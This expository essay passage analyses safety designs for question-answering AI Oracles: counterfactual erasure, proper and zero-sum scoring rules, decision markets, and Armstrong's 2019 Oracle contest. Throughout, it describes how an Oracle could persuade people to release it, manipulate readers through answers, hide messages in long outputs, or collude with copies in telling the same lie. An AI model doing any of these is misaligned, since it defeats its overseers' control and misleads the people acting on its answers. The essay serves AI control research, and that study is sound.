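Alice submits her question and the Oracle writes down a figure. A random device then triggers an erasure with a probability of, say, 1%. If there is no erasure, the operators give the Oracle a reward of zero and end its episode before Alice reads the figure. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the figure. A program stores it, waits for the company's accounts, looks up the profit in a source Alice chose in advance, and rewards the Oracle according to how close its figure was to the actual profit.

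Armstrong and O'Rorke, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a revised version of their 2017 paper, give a reward formula that amounts to

R = I × score(F, a)

Here F is the company's profit, a is the Oracle's answer, and I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there wasn't.

In the paper's worst case, escaping would earn the Oracle the highest possible reward, and at least one message would persuade somebody to release it. With this formula, that message earns nothing, because the Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its message, and by the time people can read one, the episode has ended with a reward of zero.

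The argument holds only if the Oracle doesn't know whether an erasure is coming. If it knew that none was, it would have no reason to be accurate, because every answer gets the same reward in the 99% of episodes without an erasure. The Oracle must also be unable to influence the random device. Hubinger and colleagues, who suggest a similar device for predictive models, point out that even a deceptive system couldn't manipulate a true random number generator. The scoring program, which does receive the answer, must be secure against manipulation. This is easier to arrange if the program accepts only a number.

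Alice also needs a question whose answers a program can score without help, because the answers she reads can only be as good as the scoring of the unread ones. A question about published profits works, but "Will this medical treatment work?" is a bad choice unless somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

In return, she can ask for much more information than a low-bandwidth Oracle could safely give her. One episode can cover hundreds of companies, and the reward is the sum of the scores.

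### Why the best answer is the expected profit

Suppose the score is minus the squared error, −(F − a)², and let m be the expected profit in the silent world. If there is an erasure, the expected score is

−(m − a)² − (variance of F)

The variance measures how widely the profit may vary around m. Nobody has read the answer, so it can't change m or the variance. The Oracle can reduce only the first term, which it minimizes by answering m. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the report doesn't affect the outcome, and erasing the answer ensures that it doesn't.

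An Oracle rewarded for answers that people had read could also gain by reducing the variance of the outcome, which makes it easier to predict. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's share price will be zero within a week. The company may then quickly go bankrupt, making the prediction correct and earning the system its full reward.

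Squared error is one member of a large family. For any smooth curve g that bends upward everywhere, this is a proper scoring rule:

score(F, a) = g(a) + (F − a) × g′(a)

where g′(a) is the slope of the curve at a. On average, the Oracle earns the height at m of the straight line that touches the curve at a. A line that touches an upward-bending curve lies below it everywhere else, so the Oracle earns most when the line touches at m itself. Choosing g(a) = a² gives squared error again, apart from a term that the Oracle can't affect.

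An expected value isn't always what Alice wants. If the company is equally likely to make 4 million or 8 million, the Oracle says 6 million, which is certain to be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rorke describe a version in which the Oracle names the most likely outcome and its probability. This version scores the probability with the rule above, setting F to 1 if the named outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, and requires a curve that rises as well as bending upward. An honest probability p then scores g(p) on average, so the Oracle does best by naming the outcome with the highest p. With g(p) = p², naming an outcome with a 50% chance scores 0.25 on average, while naming one with a 30% chance scores 0.09.

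The erasure rate multiplies every expected reward by the same amount, so the best answer stays the same, but a lower rate reduces the expected penalty for a bad answer. A figure that is off by 2 loses 4 points if there is an erasure, but only 0.04 points on average if erasures happen 1% of the time. A perfect reward-maximiser would still avoid that loss, but an Oracle with a slight interest in something else might accept it.

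### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. In an erased episode, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so company 1 makes 25 and company 26 makes nothing. If people read the forecast, the company makes 70% of its erased-episode profit plus 60% of the profit the Oracle predicted. The Oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took the company's identity as input, predicted a profit figure, and learned only from erased episodes.

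The network's mean squared error on erased episodes fell to zero. Its error on the answers that people read did not, because it was still predicting the silent world. The rule makes it possible to work out what happens to the company with a silent-world profit of 6:

| Published forecast | Profit that follows |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The trained Oracle predicts a profit of 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. Publishing 7.8 as a correction raises it again, to 8.88. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, which is 1.75 times the profit the company would make if nobody read a forecast. This ratio is the same for every company.

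Once the network has learned the silent-world profits, each published forecast is too low by 30% of the company's silent-world profit, so its squared error is 0.09 times the square of that profit. The squares of 0 to 25 average 212.5, so the mean squared error on read answers should settle near 19.1 if Alice asks about all the companies equally often.

The experiment clearly shows the gap between the two worlds, but it is weak evidence about safety. The network could not plan and never received a signal from the answers people read, so it couldn't have learned to exploit their reactions. A capable system might understand those reactions well, and the case for trusting it depends on the reward formula.

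"How much profit will this company make?" is not top-answer-preserving, because the best forecast is 6 if nobody reads it and 10.5 if it is announced. "Which company will make the most?" can be top-answer-preserving. If Alice publishes all 26 forecasts made as if nobody would read them, every profit rises by 30%. Company 1 makes 32.5, company 2 makes 31.2, and the full ranking stays the same.

She has to publish the whole table, because publishing a forecast for only one company can put that company first. Suppose the others stay at their silent-world profits. Company 6 makes 20 in the silent world, and a published forecast of 20 raises that to 26, which beats company 1's 25. Any of the first six companies can come first in this way. A low-bandwidth Oracle that named one company and published its silent-world profit would therefore have six answers that earn the full reward, and could choose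 among them.

That choice would disappear if the reaction were weaker. If naming a company added only half a point to its profit, company 2 would reach 24.5 and still finish behind company 1. The question would then be top-answer-preserving, and either kind of Oracle would answer "company 1". Both kinds give the same answer to every top-answer-preserving question, so Alice can use the low-bandwidth Oracle for those questions and keep all of its answers.

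By comparison, training with erasure can be slow and costly, and it gives up chances to learn from the answers people read, as Hudson and Treutlein note. At a 1% erasure rate, 500 erased episodes require 50,000 episodes in all. If Alice asked about 26 annual profits a year, one company per episode, that would take more than 1,900 years. She can shorten this by putting many companies into each episode and training the Oracle on questions that resolve within days. She can also raise the erasure rate, but then she loses more of the answers she wanted.

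### Incentive without ability

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same design with their diagrams, in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. Their theorem states that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. (They first remove arrows that carry information the system has no use for.)

An ordinary question-answering system can influence the world through its answers, and it has an incentive to do so because its reward depends on what happens in the world.

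A coin toss puts the counterfactual Oracle in either "read mode" or "reward mode". In read mode the reward is always zero, so no arrows lead to it and the Oracle has no incentive to influence the company's profit. In reward mode the profit determines the reward, which gives the Oracle that incentive. But nobody reads the answer, so there is no arrow from the answer to the world and the Oracle can't use its answer to influence the profit.

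The conclusion depends on the diagram including every arrow that exists. Everitt and colleagues warn that such diagrams are often only approximations, and they mention that players can make the video game *Super Mario* run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves. In Alice's case, a missing arrow could come from an ordinary log file. If the scoring program writes hidden answers to the log and an engineer reads it, the answer can influence the world even in reward mode.

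Holtman proposes a variant in which the Oracle always shows Alice its answer. The Oracle learns a model of the real world, then builds a second model, of an imaginary world where people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would best predict the imaginary world and displays that answer in the real one.

The Oracle has to learn what follows a blank screen, but its records contain no examples. Armstrong and O'Rorke's design solves this by erasing answers at random, so the Oracle can learn from the occasions when nobody sees its answer. Holtman suggests learning instead from times when people received an answer to some unrelated question. If the Oracle spent Monday forecasting rainfall, it can learn from Monday's records because nobody received a forecast of company 20's profit that day. This should work for unrelated questions, but a forecast for one carmaker may tell investors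 a good deal about another.

Without real erasures, people are also less likely to notice that the Oracle has learned the wrong thing. Hudson and Treutlein worry that when nobody can check what would have happened in an imaginary world, training may favour an imaginary world that is easy to predict over an accurate one. The same concern applies to asking a predictor to assume that its output will have no effect, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests as a way to avoid self-fulfilling prophecies. The paper also warns that if this assumption flatly contradicts the predictor's training data, probabilities conditional on it are undefined, and any answer could look valid. If answers are sometimes really erased, even rarely, a world in which nobody reads the answer remains possible.

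Hudson and Treutlein also distinguish what an Oracle predicts from why it gives a particular answer. Someone who answers "Who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman?" is describing an imaginary world, but may choose the answer to impress friends in the real one. Similarly, an Oracle could describe a world where nobody reads its answer, but slant the description to influence its real readers. It gains nothing by doing so under the reward formula, but this is reassuring only if training produces an Oracle that cares about nothing except the reward.

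### Whether the answer describes the wrong world

Heitzig's more basic objection is that once Alice has read the answer, the assumption that nobody would read it is false, and she knew it would be when she asked. He argues that if the outcome depends on what she and others come to believe, the silent-world answer "describes the wrong world".

He is right in the case of the profit figure. Alice reads "6" and plans for a profit of 6, but the company makes 7.8 once the answer is read. If she is deciding whether to lend it money, she may refuse a loan that the company would have repaid. If a good forecast instead made the company's managers complacent, she might lend too much.

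The objection is much weaker when announcing the top answer leaves it on top. If Alice reads the full table of forecasts and asks only which company will make the most, "company 1" is correct both in the silent world and in hers. She doesn't need to know how strongly investors react, as long as their reactions don't change which company comes first.

This reply works only if the answer is still the best description of events after people have heard it. The every-world reading of the definition guarantees that, but the own-world reading doesn't. In the coast-road example, both kinds of Oracle would say "jam", yet anyone who heard that would have done better to expect a clear road, so Heitzig's objection stands for that question.

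Even where the objection stands, a figure that assumes nobody will read it can be useful. A regulator may want to know whether a bank would survive without an encouraging forecast from a famous Oracle. The figure is also a starting point for working out the real profit. If Alice knows the 70% and 60% in the experiment's rule, she can turn 6 into 7.8 herself.

Or she can ask another predictor, "What profit would this company make if we published a forecast of 6?" For the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, this question has a single answer, 7.8, and is not circular. Somebody still has to decide which forecast to publish. Their design includes a check at that point, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds if the system said nothing. The case where the system says nothing is a useful baseline here, even though Alice never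 expects it to happen. Heitzig would rather have the Oracle report a set of values, chosen by a fixed rule, that allows for readers' reactions.

### Why Alice must not ask again after an erasure

An erasure leaves Alice without the forecast she wanted. Armstrong and O'Rorke forbid asking a second Oracle for it, because the first Oracle may predict that she will.

Take the company with a silent-world profit of 6, and suppose Alice will consult a second counterfactual Oracle if an erasure hides the first one's answer. The second Oracle earns a reward only if another erasure hides its answer too, so it says 6. But 99 times out of 100 there is no second erasure, people read that 6, and the company makes 7.8. The first Oracle's score depends on the profit that follows its own erasure, so its best answer is

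0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.78

The Oracle doesn't know whether an erasure is coming, so Alice gets 7.78 in ordinary episodes too. Because she plans to ask again in a few episodes, she never gets a forecast of what the profit would be if nobody read the answer.

If she were willing to consult up to three Oracles, the first would answer about 8.86. With no limit on the number of Oracles, the answer would be 10.5, the self-consistent forecast that erasure was supposed to avoid.

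It therefore matters whether Alice limits how many Oracles she asks. If she will stop after the third, that Oracle predicts a world in which nobody has read any forecast, and its answer determines the other two. If she will keep asking until she gets an answer, no Oracle is ever scored in a world where nobody has read a forecast. Each Oracle can then give any self-consistent forecast, provided it expects the next one to give the same forecast. There is only one such forecast for this company. For the petrol stations, "shortage" and "no shortage" were both likely to come true when announced, so the Oracles could again choose between them.

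If an erasure hides the profit forecast, then to be safe Alice has to avoid every question whose answer would reveal much about it until the accounts come out, which could take a year. If she asks for the company's sales and its costs, for example, she can recover the forecast by subtraction, and the Oracle is then learning from a world that its forecasts have influenced. Hudson and Treutlein expect people running an Oracle to want answers to all their questions, and to rephrase the ones they lost or break them into parts.

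### Two firms with an Oracle each

Alice can restrain herself but not a competitor. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual Oracle and that both firms ask about semiconductor prices. Each Oracle predicts prices as if nobody will see its own forecast, but its prediction still accounts for people seeing the other Oracle's forecast.

Suppose two firms' Oracles both forecast the profit of the company from the experiment, and investors react to whichever forecast they see. If one Oracle is going to forecast 6, the other should forecast 7.8, because that is the profit that follows a published forecast of 6. The first should then forecast 8.88, and so on. The two forecasts agree only at 10.5. Each Oracle ignores the effect of its own answer, as its designers intended, but together they give the same answer as a single Oracle that took its effect fully into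 account.

Neither Oracle could gain by changing its forecast alone, but together they are in effect searching for a self-consistent forecast. Hudson and Treutlein regard this as dangerous when more than one such forecast exists, since nobody has chosen which one the search will reach. The problem gets worse with more Oracles, because hiding one forecast out of ten changes very little.

The problem can arise with a single Oracle too. Suppose Alice's Oracle predicts a world in which it was never built. People in that world still want to know about semiconductor prices, so they would probably build another Oracle and ask it. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the imaginary world must be one where no Oracle can exist. They don't know how to train for that, and such a world may be so unlike ours that predictions about it are of little use for some purposes. Hubinger and colleagues, writing about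 predictive models, similarly would want the imagined world to contain no other AI predictors, or none that anyone listens to. Hudson and Treutlein also suggest imagining that the real Oracle is replaced by a very simple one that always gives the same probabilities. Its answers would be poor, but they would not depend on anyone else's forecast.

The two firms could also coordinate by using the same random draw. An erasure would then hide both forecasts at once, and each Oracle would earn its reward only in a world where nobody had read either forecast, so both would predict 6. This would require competitors to share a lottery and keep their promises about it, and it would not cover a third firm that stayed outside the arrangement.

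### How similar today's AI forecasters are

How much a competitor's forecast undermines an erasure depends partly on how closely it resembles the hidden forecast. If the two are nearly the same, investors learn almost everything the erasure was meant to hide.

People use language models to forecast, though the models aren't Oracles in Armstrong and O'Rorke's sense, and several studies from 2026 measured how much they resemble one another. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together exactly. It hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro estimates that consulting all three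 models is equivalent to consulting about 1.3 independent forecasters. The usual formula for n forecasters with an error correlation of r, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), gives about 1.2.

Some of that correlation would exist even without shared mistakes. If two forecasters both say 70% and 70% is exactly right, their errors are identical whether or not the event happens. Two perfect forecasters would therefore have an error correlation of 1, so the figure of 0.77 overstates how far the models share mistakes. The cause of the correlation doesn't matter for an erasure, though, because a competitor's forecast reveals the hidden one just as well if both are right.

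Copies of a single model are a more extreme case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Ten such agents had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent ones. When the ten traded in a prediction market, they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent (70.2%). If Alice asks a second copy of her Oracle after an erasure, she should expect nearly the same answer.

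Models differ enough for the differences to be useful for some purposes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models made highly correlated predictions, while Grok 4 was less like the others and contributed more than its share to the best combinations. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a method that learned weights for 15 models tended to give more weight to those whose errors were more independent of the rest. A model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with its independence and close to zero with its individual accuracy.

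Independence helps Alice if she wants to pool several forecasts, but it doesn't stop published forecasts from affecting the outcome in the silent world. Investors can act on a forecast whether or not its errors resemble those of her own Oracle. Spiro used 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out to test whether human forecasters then moved towards the models' predictions. They did, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and the forecasters had little reason to defer to the models, which were far less accurate than they were. Investors might respond quite differently to a forecast from a system that is usually right.

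If they did, Alice's erased episodes would no longer show her the silent world, and her profit forecasts would drift from 6 towards 10.5. Her ranking of the companies could still stay the same, because under the experiment's rule the self-consistent forecast is 1.75 times the silent-world profit for every company. Company 1 would make 43.75 and company 2 would make 42, so the companies would be in the same order as if nobody had forecast anything.

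## A question that asks for advice: which research project should be funded?

Alice could read a profit forecast and do nothing with it, but she asks for advice in order to act on it. Suppose she has money for research and a list of projects in machine learning, biotechnology and economics. She asks the Oracle which one to fund, and funds the one it names. With the earlier questions, she could try to stop the Oracle's answer from affecting the outcome, but advice that changed nothing would be useless to her.

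### The missing comparison

Alice will also find it hard to tell whether the advice was good. If she funds only the project that the Oracle names, she might rate its results seven out of ten a year later, but she won't know whether the other projects would have averaged four or nine.

Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest that she fund both the project the Oracle names and another drawn at random from the list. She then rewards the Oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one, and her ratings can be entirely subjective.

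If naming a project doesn't affect anyone's results, comparing it with a random other project doesn't change which answer is best. On a list of ten, a project's expected margin is its expected rating minus the average expected rating of the other nine, so the project with the highest expected rating also has the largest expected margin. The comparison helps because it removes luck that both projects share, such as a generous judge who raises both ratings equally.

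*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), a forum post inviting people to propose good questions for Oracles, gives a slightly different rule. The Oracle earns its reward if its choice beats the random one by any margin. This can change the answer. For example, suppose a list has eight ordinary projects that always rate 4, a steady one that always rates 5, and a long shot that has a 10% chance of rating 100 and otherwise rates 0. If Alice rewards the margin, the Oracle names the long shot, whose average rating is 10. If she rewards a win, it names the steady project, which beats a random rival 99% of the time, compared with 10% for the long shot.

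The post also adapts the question for a counterfactual Oracle. Alice commits to funding two random projects for a year if an erasure hides the answer, and to comparing them at the end. She then asks which project would most consistently outperform another project chosen at random. To score this, the Oracle could state, for every pair of projects, the chance that one beats the other. After an erasure, a program scores the forecast for the pair that Alice funded. The choice of pair doesn't depend on the Oracle's answer and any pair could be chosen, so the Oracle does best by giving an honest forecast for each.

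Alice then pays for a comparison only after an erasure, whereas with a low-bandwidth Oracle she pays for a random project every time. But each erasure tests only one pair of projects. A list of 30 projects has 435 pairs, and Armstrong's example of a million projects has about 500 billion.

### What Alice does after a blank answer

The definition of a top-answer-preserving question starts from the world where the Oracle says nothing, so Alice has to decide what she would do in that case. If she would fund nothing, every project scores zero and all the answers tie. If she would fund her own favourite, only that project can score above zero, so it is the top answer even if it is poor. She can avoid both problems by choosing the project by lottery, and S(a | ∅) can then stand for how well project a would do if the lottery picked it.

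In an invented example with two projects, P and Q, an endorsement from the Oracle attracts staff and donors. P is already well known and gains little from it, while Q is obscure and gains a lot.

| | Chance of success if the lottery picks it | Chance of success if the Oracle names it |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.65 |

The top answer in the silent world is P. An Oracle that earns one point when the project it names succeeds will name Q, so the question is not top-answer-preserving on the own-world reading. It also fails the every-world reading, because naming Q causes a shift of 0.25, which is enough to overcome P's lead of 0.1 and put Q ahead.

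Funding a second project for comparison doesn't reliably restore P as the Oracle's answer. If P and Q are the only projects, naming P earns 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 and naming Q earns 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, so the Oracle has no reason to prefer either. If the list also includes a project R with a 0.3 chance of success, naming Q earns 0.25 on average and naming P earns 0.20, so the Oracle names Q.

### Whether naming Q is a mistake

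If Alice wanted to know which project was better, Q is the wrong answer. Other funders may take the Oracle's answer as a judgment of the science and fund similar work. Q will probably succeed, which will seem to confirm that judgment. The endorsement may also do less good than it appears to, because if Q succeeds by hiring three good researchers away from other projects, research as a whole may be no better off.

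If Alice wants the best result from her money, Q is good advice. Out of a hundred such decisions, 65 would succeed if the Oracle named Q and only 55 if it named P. The new staff and donors are real effects of her decision. Heitzig's complaint that a silent-world answer describes the wrong world is strongest here, because P is the better choice only if nobody hears the Oracle's recommendation.

For a funder who cares about results, the case for Q seems stronger, but it depends on how people interpret the answer. Staff and donors move to Q because they think the Oracle has judged the science. If they learn that it names whichever project gains most from being named, they may give its answer less weight. If both boosts fall below half their original size, P is the better choice again.

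An advice question can fail the test without producing bad advice. Alice learns from the failure that she has been asking two questions with different answers. If she wants to know about merit, she can ask a counterfactual Oracle, which will say P. She can also fund the low-bandwidth Oracle's choice without telling anyone where the idea came from, in which case Q gets no boost and both Oracles say P.

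### Judges who know which project the Oracle named

The Oracle's endorsement can raise a project's rating without improving the research, because a judge who knows the answer may lean towards it, as the clinic's pathologist might.

If the Oracle's endorsement added the same amount to every project's rating, the order would stay the same. But judges are easier to sway about some kinds of work than others. Suppose a judge who didn't know which project the Oracle had named would rate P at 6 and Q at 5.5. P is an engineering project with a measurable result, so an endorsement adds only 0.2 to its rating. Q is a work of theory, and an endorsement adds 1.5. The Oracle therefore gets a higher rating by naming Q (7) than by naming P (6.2). Here Alice has no reason to be pleased with Q, because its higher rating doesn't reflect better research.

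Blinding the judge removes this bias. A program can keep the Oracle's answer hidden, pick the random project, and give Alice the two names in random order. The program reveals which one the Oracle chose only after she has funded both and the judge has rated both. The teams shouldn't know either, since a team that knew would probably mention it.

An entrant in *Contest* proposed stricter blinding. The Oracle ranks a million possible experiments. A program picks three of them at random, people carry them out, and independent experts rank them by how much practical knowledge they produced. The Oracle earns a reward only if it ranked the three in the same order as the experts. The program then reveals the Oracle's ten highest-ranked experiments, in random order, and deletes the rest of the ranking. Nobody sees any of the ranking until the experts have finished, so this question is answer-independent.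 People could run the three experiments before switching the Oracle on.

However, a list of ten experiments out of a million carries about 177 bits, compared with about 20 for a single name, so it leaves much more room for a hidden message. Alice can remove the motive to send one by having the program settle the reward and end the episode before revealing the list.

### Why forecasts of every option can mislead

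Alice might prefer to get a forecast for every project and make the choice herself. Economists study this arrangement as a "decision market", which Robin Hanson proposed. Experts forecast what would happen under each option, the decision maker picks one, and the market cancels all bets on the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how an expert can profit from misleading the decision maker. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes A's chance is 70% and agrees with the figure for B. Correcting A's figure earns nothing if the manager hires B, because the market then cancels the bets on A. So the expert raises A's figure to 70% and pushes B's below that. The manager hires A, and the expert is rewarded for improving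 the forecast for A.

A single forecaster has a similar incentive. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave an example in 2010 that fits research projects. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it reports both chances honestly, Alice funds the better project and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims the better project has only a 20% chance, she funds the worse one and the expected score rises to −0.56, because the worse project's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive if Alice always picks the option with the best forecast.

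Chen and colleagues fix it by making the choice partly random. If Alice chooses an option with probability d, she divides the forecaster's score for that option by d:

expected score = sum over options of d × (score / d) = sum over options of score

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. The clinic used the same correction when it checked only one "no" in ten.

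The method works only if every option, including the bad ones, has some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that otherwise no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about all the options. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that none of them is zero. Alice can therefore choose the best-looking project nearly every time. But if she gives a project a 1% chance, she has to multiply its score by 100, and the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance shrinks. She may not mind that, since an Oracle's reward costs her no money, but she still has to fund a poor project now and then. Armstrong's counterfactual version also meets the condition, because any pair of projects might receive money after an erasure.

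### Paying for results

Alice could instead reward the Oracle for the project's results and ignore the accuracy of its forecasts. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) works out which payments lead an expert to recommend the best option and forecast its value honestly. All of them amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. An expert who owns shares wants the project to do well, and the price at which the expert stops buying shows how much the project is likely to be worth.

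These payments can't reward the expert for predicting anything else, such as how widely the results might vary. Suppose the best project could end in any of four equally likely ways, while a poor one is certain to fail. Under a common accuracy score, an honest forecast earns 1 point for the poor project and a quarter of a point for the best one, so the expert would recommend the poor project.

If an Oracle has a share in the result of whichever project it names, it will name Q in the earlier example. Q is the right advice by this standard, because the standard measures only how well the decision turns out.

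Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that an expert should not be able to bet against the project, since the expert would then profit from its failure. The random comparison gives the Oracle such a bet against the random project, because its reward is the named project's result minus the random project's result. Suppose naming Q draws staff away from the other projects and lowers their average chance of success from 0.4 to 0.3. The Oracle's expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.35 because the other projects have become worse. Alice can avoid this by rewarding the Oracle for the named project's result alone, if she trusts her ratings enough to do without a comparison.

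### Scoring two Oracles against each other

Paying for results requires Alice to say how good each result is, which can be difficult. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows how she could get honest forecasts without rating results or choosing at random. She asks two or more forecasters about every option and scores each forecaster by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The scores always add up to zero. Steering Alice towards an easily predicted project no longer helps a forecaster, because it makes the other forecasters more accurate too.

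Suppose Alice asks two forecasters about the same two projects, which have 50% and 25% chances of success. For each project, she believes the more favourable forecast, and she funds the project that looks best. If both forecasters are honest, she funds the better project and each scores zero. If one claims that the better project has only a 20% chance, Alice still funds it because the other says 50%. The dishonest forecaster's accuracy score is −0.92 and the honest one's is −0.69, so the dishonest forecaster loses 0.23 points by lying. If both make the same false claim, either can gain by switching to the truth.

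Hudson proves, as his main theorem, that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under these rules, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. The decision maker takes her most preferred option in every equilibrium. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this result. Alice can find the best of 1,000 projects in about ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting the list in half.

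The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. The strict incentive to be honest covers only the option that Alice takes. If she wants honest forecasts for other options, she can choose at random among the options she would be willing to accept. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires her to risk taking a disastrous option.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. He deliberately trained models so that they could learn to influence the simulated decision maker's choice. With ordinary scoring, the models became the most accurate about whichever action she chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose early and then fell sharply. Her results also stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, than with zero-sum scoring, where both accuracy and results kept improving. In a second experiment,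 zero-sum scoring between two slightly different predictions from one model removed manipulation the model had already learned. It did so faster and more fully than training that only took away the reward for manipulation.

The simulation result is encouraging, but it used no real-world data, and a capable Oracle might have goals besides its score. If two copies both favored a certain project, they could tell the same lie and each would still score zero. The theorem rules this out only because either copy could score higher by telling the truth, and that incentive has little effect if both give the project more weight than the score.

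For P and Q, the main benefit of asking for forecasts is that Alice can separate each project's merit from the effect of the Oracle's endorsement. She can ask about four options, and honest answers would be 0.5 for funding P quietly, 0.55 for funding P and announcing that the Oracle chose it, 0.4 for funding Q quietly, and 0.65 for funding Q with the same announcement. She has to list the announcements as separate options. Hudson warns that the answers can influence the outcome again when the options are too vague, as when a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about what to order. Alice also gives up some of the safety of a short answer, because four whole percentages carry about 27 bits from each Oracle.

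### The $1,000 contest for good questions

Armstrong accepted entries for his contest until the end of August 2019. He offered $350 for the best question for each Oracle design, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants had to say which Oracle they meant, how long the episode would last and how to calculate the reward by the end of the episode. They generally couldn't use other Oracles on the same problem.

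Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize for several related entries. One asks the Oracle to predict the best posts that will appear on the Alignment Forum in some future period if nobody sees its answer. Armstrong thought the best entries for this design used the Oracle to speed up difficult human work by revealing what people would have achieved on their own. Although it doesn't matter for a counterfactual Oracle, the question would probably fail the top-answer test, because researchers who had read the predicted posts would move on and write different ones.

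Wei Dai also shared the low-bandwidth prize, for a question about crime. The Oracle names a place to search for evidence of the most serious crime that someone is committing or planning. The police search there, and the reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. If S(a | ∅) stands for what a search of place a would find, this question can pass, because the evidence already exists and naming a place doesn't change what is there if the police arrive before the suspects hear about it. But the list of answers is long, with about five trillion places, or 42 bits, if the Earth's surface is divided into ten-metre squares. A list for a single city would be much shorter.

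The other low-bandwidth winner, William_S, proposed a way to criticise plans for building a safe AI. People list possible lines of criticism, and the Oracle picks one. They spend some time on that line and on another chosen at random, and reward the Oracle if its choice proves more useful. This is the research-funding question on a smaller scale, and it has the same weakness. People who know which line the Oracle picked may work harder on it or judge it more kindly. If they don't know, the question should be top-answer-preserving. A similar entry asked which paragraph of a safety proposal most deserved further thought, and its author conceded that the reward would favour apparent insight over actual insight.

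Some of Wei Dai's other entries also do well on the test. One asks for the most serious bug in a piece of software, which is there whether or not the Oracle names it. Another asks for the most underrated comment on a forum, and judges score that comment among random ones without knowing which the Oracle picked. His most general entry asks which course of action on a list would have the best consequences. Like the funding question, it can fail the test and still produce good advice. The forum user cousin_it pointed out a worse danger. If one action would lead people to stop a dangerous AI and another would let that AI win and give the Oracle the maximum reward, the Oracle will recommend the second.

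The largest of the smaller prizes, $150, went to cousin_it for finding a flaw in counterfactual Oracles that can give long answers. Suppose Alice plans to respond to an erasure by waiting a week and then writing down whatever she most wishes she had known, and she asks the Oracle to predict that message. If a dangerous AI took over during that week, it could write the message instead, and an accurate Oracle would pass it on to her. With a series of Oracles whose forecasts overlap in time, she could receive a message written decades later. One partial remedy from the discussion is to stop using week-long Oracles for a week after any erasure.

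Paul Christiano, who won $50 for criticising another entry, objected to predicting a system's behaviour from its rewards. Training won't necessarily produce a system that behaves in the way that earns the highest reward, so he wanted arguments about which systems training would select. His objection applies to every reward scheme in this section, since each relies on the Oracle seeking its reward.

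One of Armstrong's own sample questions would probably fail the test. He would ask a low-bandwidth Oracle which of his friends would surprise him most over the next two weeks, and check its answer at the end. After reading the name, he would expect something from that friend and be harder to surprise. He could fix this by having a program hide the name until the two weeks were over.

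## A question about a probability: how likely is a start-up to succeed?

The funder only needed to know which project was best, but the founder of a start-up may want a probability. She asks the Oracle how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A high figure attracts money and helps her keep her staff, and a low one does the opposite.

Numerical answers are the hardest to preserve because even a slight influence changes the exact figure. If a forecast of 42% raises a start-up's chance of success to 44%, the forecast is wrong.

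Restricting the Oracle to coarser answers can make a question top-answer-preserving. A start-up might have a 42% chance of success if the Oracle says nothing and a 44% chance if it gives any figure, because the publicity attracts one more investor. Alice scores the answer by its squared error. If the list of allowed answers contains every whole percentage, the top answer is 42% when the Oracle is silent and 44% when it answers. If the list contains only multiples of ten, the top answer is 40% in both cases, so the question is top-answer-preserving. The shorter list also limits a hidden message to about 3.5 bits instead of 6.7.

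Rounding doesn't always preserve the top answer. If the chance rose from 44% to 46%, the top answer on the list of tens would change from 40% to 50%. If the silent-world chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, a two-point rise changes the top answer for one start-up in five. A list of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% reduces that to about one in twelve, but its answers can be more than 12 points off.

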